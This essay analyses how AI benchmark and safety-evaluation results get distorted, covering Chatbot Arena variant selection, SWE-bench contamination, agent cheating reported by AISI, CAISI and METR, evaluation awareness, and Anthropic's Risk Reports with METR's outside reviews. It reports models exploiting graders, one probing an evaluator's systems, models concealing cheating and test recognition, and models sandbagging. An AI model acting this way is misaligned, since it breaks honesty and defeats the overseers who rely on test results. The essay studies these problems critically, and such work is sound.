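*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests between 243 models and found that some developers had tested several unreleased variants on the site under disguised names, without having to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory tested any.

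A developer that can choose which score to publish gains from luck. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants with a true score of 1,200, and random variation in the votes adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring above 1,220, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is two standard deviations above the true score, so a developer that publishes only that score gains about 20 points without improving the model.

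Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. On average, the best of two scores is 0.56 standard deviations too high, the best of 10 is 1.54 and the best of 50 is 2.25. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site allow each developer perhaps three private variants at a time and publish every score. A limit of three alone would still leave an average gain of 0.85 standard deviations, so publishing every score matters more.

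Ten points is a realistic figure for the noise. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, replies that the difference is ordinary statistical noise because the margins overlap. That is correct, but it also means that a developer who could choose which score to publish could have gained four places by luck.

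LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes. That implies noise of about 5 points in each score, so testing 27 variants would gain about 10 points. Counting only luck, the two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a lead of 10 to 20 points wins 51% to 53% of direct contests. This is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model several places in the ranking where scores are close together.

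Singh and colleagues also give much larger but less reliable figures from a simulation. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in their text, but about 100 points for 10 in their summary of the same results. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical objection, points out that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. If one variant is truly better, helping its developer find it is "part of a benchmark's job".

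The objection has force, but a variant that wins more votes is better only at winning votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly stronger on different internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, a wider gap than luck usually produces, and nine other models ranked between them. Visitors apparently preferred one version, though the developer's own tests had not clearly favoured either. According to The Decoder, the site's operators called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people. An earlier reply disappointed Willison, who blogs about software and AI, because it did not address the hidden scores, which would help outsiders judge how well a developer is doing.

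New votes gradually dilute the lucky gain in the chosen variant's score. If the score rests on 2,000 votes from the private test and 2,000 later ones, half of the gain remains. After 18,000 later votes, a tenth remains. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Discarding the votes cast before the developer chose the variant would remove the gain at once. Neither measure would help if the developer had fitted the model to voters' tastes.

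Developers can do such fitting with data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena examples in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, much as the pupils in the anonymous American district did not carry their gains in maths over to the old test. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that scores on ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena are 98.6% correlated. But a correlation among existing models may not hold once developers train for one of the tests, which was Goodhart's original point.

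Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the ranking, and LMArena is defending its own product. LMArena says that every developer may test privately, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that large companies submit more variants because they build more. The researchers could not see the scores of other companies' private variants. They showed that Meta could select among 27 scores, but not how much it gained.

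### Test problems that models had already seen

A developer may also fit a model to a test without meaning to, by training it on public material that contains the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a fault that programmers have since repaired in a public software project. The model receives the faulty code and a description of the fault, and hidden tests check its repair.

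OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this set. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to get information about it from a model made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away too much. All three models questioned could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems.

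This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training. It does not show that any developer deliberately targeted the test, because the problems come from public code that many companies use. The audit did not determine how much of each model's score came from memory, but OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

The audit also found a different fault, which lowers scores. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had not consistently solved, and judged that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some hidden tests accepted only code with a particular name or structure that was not in the description, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. These flaws affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The best published score by then was 80.9%.

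As models approach that ceiling, further gains become more suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a detail that was missing from the problem's description but appeared in the release notes of a later version of the software. A correct answer to a badly set question can therefore suggest that a model has already seen the answer.

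OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The share of the successor's public problems that the best models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that test too. Much of the rise may reflect real progress. But if the new problems also come from public code, replacing a public test only delays contamination.

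### Models that exploit the test

A model that can run programs or search the internet has other ways to get a high score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched the records of its past tests for cases where models had used them. Hamin and Edelman define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice. A model may find an answer it should not have had access to, or satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task.

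The table shows the share of test records in which a model succeeded by cheating.

| Test | By finding the answer | By satisfying the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 0.3% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (known security flaws) | – | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures because CAISI searched the records with an AI tool that may have missed cases. CAISI reported that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The highest figure also partly reflects flaws in the test, since several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. Repairing those tasks would lower the figure without any change in the models.

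The definition does not require an intention to deceive. NIST's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intention, not the model's, matters for the accuracy of a test. A model that misunderstood the rules gets the same undeserved score as one that ignored them. Developers may still be partly responsible, because they train models by rewarding success on automatically graded tasks. A model that finds a loophole during training is rewarded and can learn to look for more.

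The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking in its own hacking tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted it to. In one case, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's own systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful cheating that inflated them.

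When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI's figures are minimums, since its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters more. NIST describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made common tests impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different tasks and a model can pass an impossible test only by cheating.

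### Three scores for one model

Testers who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

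| Treatment of the cheated tasks | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

How testers score cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers exclude the four tasks it cheated on, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below 40 hours under the first method and above 40 hours under the other two. METR had few long tasks, and excluding those with cheating left it with no data for several of the most informative ones.

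METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, so the model gets no credit for a task it did not do properly. This is strict for a capability ranking but lenient for a danger threshold, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating.

A model that cheats on a problem can sometimes also solve it without cheating. In a correction, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 11 problems in a web research test in an unintended way. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers and ran those problems again, the model still solved eight. Testers can't assume the same proportion for METR's much longer software tasks, but they would learn more by closing the loophole and rerunning the cheated tasks than by choosing how to count them.

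METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

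METR was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models appeared to cheat much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to hide their cheating. A lower measured rate is therefore reassuring only if testers can still detect cheating as well as before.

### Models that recognise a test

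Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers can measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, counting how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning, or looking for signs of recognition in its internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

The rate at which a model recognises tests and the rate at which it says so can move in opposite directions. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that, in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that its own measure of spoken awareness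 had improved while the model could often recognise tests without saying so.

Results for Anthropic's later models are also mixed:

- For Claude Mythos Preview, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, gives a rate of about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, judging by internal activity. Spoken awareness was about 30% higher than in Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them.
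- Anthropic noticed some signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, and a tendency to reason about how graders would judge its answers. It thought these had only modest effects on behaviour.
- Anthropic describes spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models.

Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time*, a secondary account, reports that Anthropic found signs that Claude was aware of being tested in 26% of cases on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. These percentages cannot be compared directly because the researchers used different methods and tests.

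The share of tests that a model recognises also means little without its rate of false alarms, because a model that took every conversation for a test would recognise every test. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, a model that flags 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary conversations would correctly flag 800 of every million conversations and wrongly flag 199,800. Only about one flagged conversation in 250 would be a test. The model would still be good at telling tests from ordinary conversations, much as Volkswagen's software could recognise a test even though it began every trip in its cleaner mode.

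Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will take the action in about 2% of them, and testers will underestimate the rate by a factor of five. In 1,000 tests they would still see about 20 cases, but they would see only about one if the model recognised 99% of tests.

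Behaving differently in a test can also make a model look worse. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* describes a study in which Xiong and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use. The models then became more honest and less deceptive, so the original prompts had made them look less trustworthy. O'Brien also describes experiments in which some models deliberately underperformed when a high score would have had consequences for them.

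Models recognising that they are being tested is probably a greater problem for tests of how they tend to behave than for tests of what they can do. A model that recognises a behavioural test can act well during it, but recognising a hard programming problem does not give it the solution unless it remembers that from training. In tests of dangerous abilities, the concern is that a model that recognises the test would hide what it can do. A high score is stronger evidence against this than a low score.

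### How far the defeat-device comparison holds

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that much of this is the same thing as Volkswagen's software. Under its definition, a system has a defeat device if something in the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use, a concealed change in behaviour depends on that signal, and the result looks better in the test than in use on the measure that decides the outcome. A model that openly refuses a request because the request looks like a test would not qualify, since it conceals nothing. Nor would a model that merely does worse on unfamiliar questions.

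The definition fits best where a model recognises a behavioural test and acts better because of it. Recognising the test corresponds to Volkswagen's distance curves, and the change in behaviour corresponds to the cleaner engine mode. High evaluation awareness establishes only the first part of the definition, so researchers also have to show that it changes the model's behaviour.

The comparison is looser for the preprint's main commercial example. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its rules had not matched what it expected, published more than 2,000 of the contests and revised its policy. Neither version had to recognise a test, because Meta knew which one it was sending to the site. This is more like a manufacturer sending a specially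 prepared car to the laboratory. Checking whether the tested and released versions were identical would expose the difference, but searching the public version for a hidden switch would not.

The preprint also counts contamination as a defeat device, on the grounds that familiar questions trigger better answers. This stretches the idea, because a model that has memorised a software repair will also produce it for an ordinary user who asks about the same fault. Its score is misleading because the questions no longer represent the wider task, as with pupils drilled on past papers. A model that cheats by exploiting a grader need not recognise a test either, since it may take the same shortcut in ordinary work.

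The largest difference from the Volkswagen case is intent. Engineers built the mechanism into Volkswagen's cars on purpose, but a model could develop a similar one without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that depends on recognising a test. The preprint therefore leaves intent out of its definition. That is sensible for deciding whether to trust a score but less helpful for deciding whom to blame, and the preprint leaves open how the law should treat a device that no one installed.

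The preprint classes 19 of its 30 documented cases as having emerged in training and 11 as the work of an operator. These numbers do not show which origin is more common, because the cases were chosen to fill a grid of types, with no more than two in each cell. The preprint also relies partly on experiments whose prompts described the training situation to the model, and critics have questioned whether behaviour under such prompts emerged without help.

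Investigators have fewer ways to prove how gaming works in an AI model than in ordinary software. Contag and colleagues could trace the mechanism in Volkswagen's code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers with no labels or comments. Researchers can sometimes find internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test and alter it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They cannot yet do this reliably in the largest models.

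The remedy applies to AI models better than the diagnosis does. The preprint proposes keeping a task the same while varying one cue at a time, such as the question's format, the user's apparent identity or signs of monitoring. If behaviour changes sharply with only one cue, the model may be using that cue to recognise tests. The method resembles driving slightly altered versions of an official test cycle, and it needs no access to the model's internals. However, it can miss cues that nobody thought to vary, and changing a cue can also alter the task. The preprint contains no experiments showing how well the method works.

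### When a low score is the better result

Whether a distortion helps a developer depends on what the test is for. The table assumes that nobody notices and corrects for the distortion.

| Distortion | Effect on the score | In a capability ranking | At a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best of many scores | Too high | Flatters the model | Overstates the danger |
| Test answers in the training data | Too high | Flatters the model | Overstates the danger |
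| Counting successful cheating as success | Too high | Flatters the model | May overstate the danger |
| Counting all cheating as failure | May be too low | Penalises the model | May understate the danger |
| Faulty tests that reject correct answers | Too low | Penalises the model | Understates the danger |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Penalises the model | Understates the danger |

Counting cheating as success does not necessarily overstate the danger, because finding loopholes can itself be a dangerous ability. A model that breaks out of a hacking test has failed the assigned task but has also shown some skill at hacking.

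The ranking evidence therefore shows at most that companies pay close attention to a score that brings them publicity, and that at least one submitted a version it did not release. It cannot show that developers push dangerous-capability scores down, although the same statistical effect could lower those scores. A developer that tested 27 equally dangerous variants and reported the lowest result would understate the danger by two standard deviations on average.

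Selecting a weak model would be expensive, because customers pay for abilities that overlap with the dangerous ones. A model that is poor at finding security flaws is probably also less useful to programmers. A developer that wanted a low result could instead put little effort into testing the model, or test an early version, and still sell the full ability to its customers. Outsiders would have more trouble seeing this than 27 entries on a public ranking.

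Safety tests that count refusals also create an incentive to make a model look cautious. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, even though a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to help. Anthropic recommends also testing for unnecessary refusals, which makes it harder to improve one score by worsening the other.

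Researchers could check whether developers understate dangerous abilities by comparing a developer's pre-release results with those of outside testers who examine the same version and try as hard as a capable attacker would. If the outsiders' scores were consistently higher, that would suggest the developer's tests had been too weak. The outsiders would need to test soon after release or use only methods that existed at the time, because techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving and could fully explain a gap found a year later.

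## Overall risk judgment in place of thresholds for AI

Tests of dangerous abilities can overstate or understate what a model can do, and the developer usually decides how to interpret the results. In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, in which it gathers whatever it considers relevant to the danger from its models and judges the overall risk, without letting any single score decide the outcome. This approach relies almost entirely on discretionary judgment, but the company making the judgment is also the one being assessed.

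### How Anthropic produces a Risk Report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, as well as any internal-only models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in an earlier report. The cutoff date for coverage can be up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly more dangerous.

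The company starts from threat models, which are specific ways that an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. For each one, it presents its tests and other evidence, describes its safeguards and estimates the risk that remains despite them. It then judges the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also review its previous report and disclose any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described there.

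Anthropic's own specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then pass the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors. The board and the trust need to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

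The public version may leave out material for legal reasons, or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each cut exists and tries to give a short reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the complete text. Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance received it.

An outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully assess the conclusion. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can declare that it omits this much. But the company judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it can avoid a compulsory review by concluding that none has. Since April the trust has been able to request a review even when one isn't compulsory, which narrows the loophole.

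The reviewer also gets the report late, after the chief executive has approved it and within a week of its submission to the board. Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The company hopes to have reviewers finish before the board sees the report, and may later require this.

### An argument with many steps

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), is 186 pages long. In the chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. For example, it considers severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment very unlikely, and thinks its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed.

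An argument like this lets a company make many small favourable estimates. Suppose it puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 2%, the chance that such a model could act on it at 10% and the chance that monitoring would miss it at 30%. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.06%. A more pessimistic assessor who doubles each number gets 0.48%, eight times as much. Each of the lower figures might be defensible, so a critic could not show which was wrong.

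The multiplication also treats the steps as independent. A model that recognised when it was being tested might behave well in every test, which would weaken several steps at once. Anthropic lists this among the chapter's limitations and says evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The chapter also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The review might catch errors of reasoning, but it does not make the assessment more independent.

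### What a threshold would have missed

A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August is a good argument for judging the whole case. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company went 11 months without its bioweapon filters on exchanges between its models and contractors. A fixed criterion for how well the filters resist jailbreaks would not have revealed this, because filters can pass such a test and still be switched off somewhere. A duty to report departures from the described safeguards covers this kind of lapse.

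Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict on the risk, which it had reached without knowing about the gap in its safeguards. Even an assessor with complete discretion can consider only the information it has.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's security-focused reading of the document, notes that the company's rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. A developer with only a numerical cut-off would have had to declare the threshold crossed or find harder tests, whereas Anthropic could consider other evidence, such as the pace of its research.

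Judgment also changes the consequences of admitting a risk. Karnofsky felt pressure under the old policy because declaring that a threshold had been crossed could have meant a pause. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If it uses that small contribution to justify going ahead, it has to compare its rivals' models and safeguards with its own, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust then have to agree. These requirements are a much lighter burden than stopping work for years, so the company has less reason to deny the risk.

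Reports so far provide little evidence on whether this works. Neither of the two ratings that worsened in August rose above "low", so Anthropic did not have to defend going ahead with a model it considered highly dangerous on either count. Williams and Freund also expect the public to react less to a report that finds an unacceptable risk and defends the release anyway than it would to a pause. Such a report may therefore do the company little harm, but it may also alarm few people.

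OpenAI still uses named risk levels. It used its discretion to apply stricter safeguards when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" as a precaution, whereas a Risk Report can move Anthropic's view of the risk up or down.

### A best guess just below two

Anthropic's remaining threshold for automated AI research depends heavily on the company's choice of words. It requires that the rate of progress has doubled, that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. In its public report in August, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

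Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate as a best guess, but readers could not tell whether "not yet" meant 1.3 or 1.97.

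METR investigated inside Anthropic for 11 weeks before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes her view that the threshold "has already been crossed".

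The measurements do not settle the question. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, gives METR's main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the true rate is 2 times the earlier one, AI's share would be 0.8 of the additional 1.0, which would fit the policy's words "substantially attributable".

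METR's estimate describes October, while Anthropic's report concerned models from July, so Anthropic could have been right at the time. Anthropic had also revised the threshold five weeks before publishing the report. The new text clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI only offsets other factors that slow progress, keeping the overall rate steady. This exception would not apply to METR's finding, since METR measured a rise in the overall rate.

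A critic can accuse a company of crossing a sharp limit, but with an overall judgment like Anthropic's, a critic can only argue that the company chose the favourable end of a wide range. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no longer takes such documents literally. He expects a leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still prefer companies to honour thresholds they consider mistaken, because a commitment is hard to rely on if the company drops it whenever it disagrees.

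### Homework and its markers

Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", since it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact from its reports. They still see the reports as a real gain in transparency, especially about internal models that outsiders would otherwise know little about. When they wrote, no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way.

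Anthropic's handling of its safety goals shows why self-grading needs checking. In February, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The goal covered its filters for chemical and biological weapons and was due by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded it as complete in October, nearly three months early, after the company compared an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters. That comparison may be sensible if Anthropic ran no separate bounty for chemical weapons, but the company set the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result itself.

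Karnofsky responds to the worry about self-assessment by arguing that people can compare rival companies' reports in public. If two developers of similar models rate the same danger differently, one low and the other high, each will have to explain the difference. This could discourage unusually favourable readings, but it would not correct a bias that all the companies share, and it requires rivals to publish reports that cover the same questions. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's reports broadly match documents that companies must produce under California's SB 53 and are expected to produce under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those documents would help with a public comparison only if outsiders could read them.

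Anthropic concedes part of the problem in its policy, warning that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

### Outsiders who judge

Who judges risk and how they judge it are separate choices. A developer can favour a convenient answer whether it is picking a cut-off or writing a long opinion. In the Gujarat audit experiment, the emission limit stayed the same, but auditors reported more honestly once plants no longer chose and paid them. An independent assessor might similarly improve Risk Reports without a return to fixed thresholds.

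*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its internal models, security and decision-making, and set their own criteria instead of checking the tests that the company selected. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more access and less trust in the company's statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. By this standard, reviewers today can find a weak argument but could miss deliberate deception by a developer.

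The paper's proposals for keeping auditors independent of the companies they assess include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that prevent a company from shopping for a lenient firm. It also proposes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they have experience of such work but also an interest in demand for it.

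Most of the published reviews have come from METR. The table shows five.

| Date of review | Subject | What METR saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic's pilot risk report | Full and redacted drafts, and answers to questions | METR and Anthropic both revised their documents |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The full text and other internal material | METR found most of the evidence clearly presented |
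| February–March 2026 (assessment period) | AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | METR published six main findings on the risk of agents deliberately causing harm |
| May 2026 | The chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report | Additional non-public material | METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion |
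| November 2026 | The same chapter in the August report | A private version, internal data and staff interviews | METR agreed that the risk was low but thought a crossing plausible |

In the pilot, METR questioned Anthropic's arguments while the company was still drafting, so the final text reflected some of the exchange. For its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy. The evaluators also read five passages missing from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Early involvement lets a reviewer correct mistakes before they matter, but a reviewer who has helped shape a report may find it harder to condemn.

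METR (2026) showed in May that an outsider could publicly find Anthropic's reasoning inadequate. Such a finding is useful even if Anthropic's conclusion is right, because weak reasoning may lead to the wrong conclusion about the next model. But the review appeared more than two months after the February report, and the November review came about 12 weeks after the August report, so neither could have affected the decisions it examined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions change.

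The assessment of four companies came closest to the comparison Karnofsky has in mind, because one assessor put similar questions to all of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies volunteered to take part, so the exercise provides no evidence about developers that would refuse.

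### Payment, access and publication

METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn investigation, though it did get free use of the company's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. A developer can also influence an assessor through access. METR can't study internal models without it, and a company can respond to a harsh review by offering less access next time. An assessor that expects this has a reason to soften its criticism even if it is unpaid.

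Anthropic's rules for a compulsory review exclude any organisation with a financial stake in the company. They also exclude individual reviewers, and their superiors, who hold such a stake or have close personal relationships with its staff. But the company still proposes the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them. A company can benefit from this choice even if every assessor is honest. Suppose four qualified assessors would independently rate a risk at 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. Their average is 3.75%, but a company that can guess their ratings and choose one assessor gets a rating of 1%.

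In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access. In the first, an evaluator answers a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may challenge publicly. The third gives an evaluator access much like an employee's, with similar publication rights. METR is the only organisation in the third tier so far. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

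Reviewers' freedom to publish was hard to agree on. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still in the first tier, has published a pilot review of the February report and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. If a reviewer needs permission to publish, readers will not know whether a favourable review was the only one the company commissioned, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena could not see how many variants Meta had tested.

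The November assessment shows the limits of a right to publish when the company can still redact the evidence. METR published its conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was allowed to reveal that evidence had been removed and that its findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning behind the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which METR considers substantially uncertain.

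ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster and so add to the danger. This is a serious reason, but it also covers commercially valuable information that Anthropic would want to keep secret even if it posed no danger. METR saw both the evidence and the cuts, so it can judge the justification better than the public can. The public has to trust METR, which has less to gain than Anthropic from a reassuring answer.

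McCandlish also pointed out that this investigation was separate from the embedded team and had started well before it. The embedded evaluators had begun work by mid-October, but the November findings did not come from their new access. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In September, six companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors that bank regulators place permanently in large banks, but a bank cannot remove its inspectors.

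### Hiding, drawing and spreading the criteria

An assessment system has options besides a published threshold and an assessor's general impression. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* suggests several ways to make a measure harder to exploit, including secrecy, randomisation, diversification and choosing the measure after the work is done.

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training a model on the answers, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested, and the developer may see the questions anyway if the tests run on its own computers. Secrecy also protects the assessor's mistakes from criticism, as the argument over bank stress tests showed.

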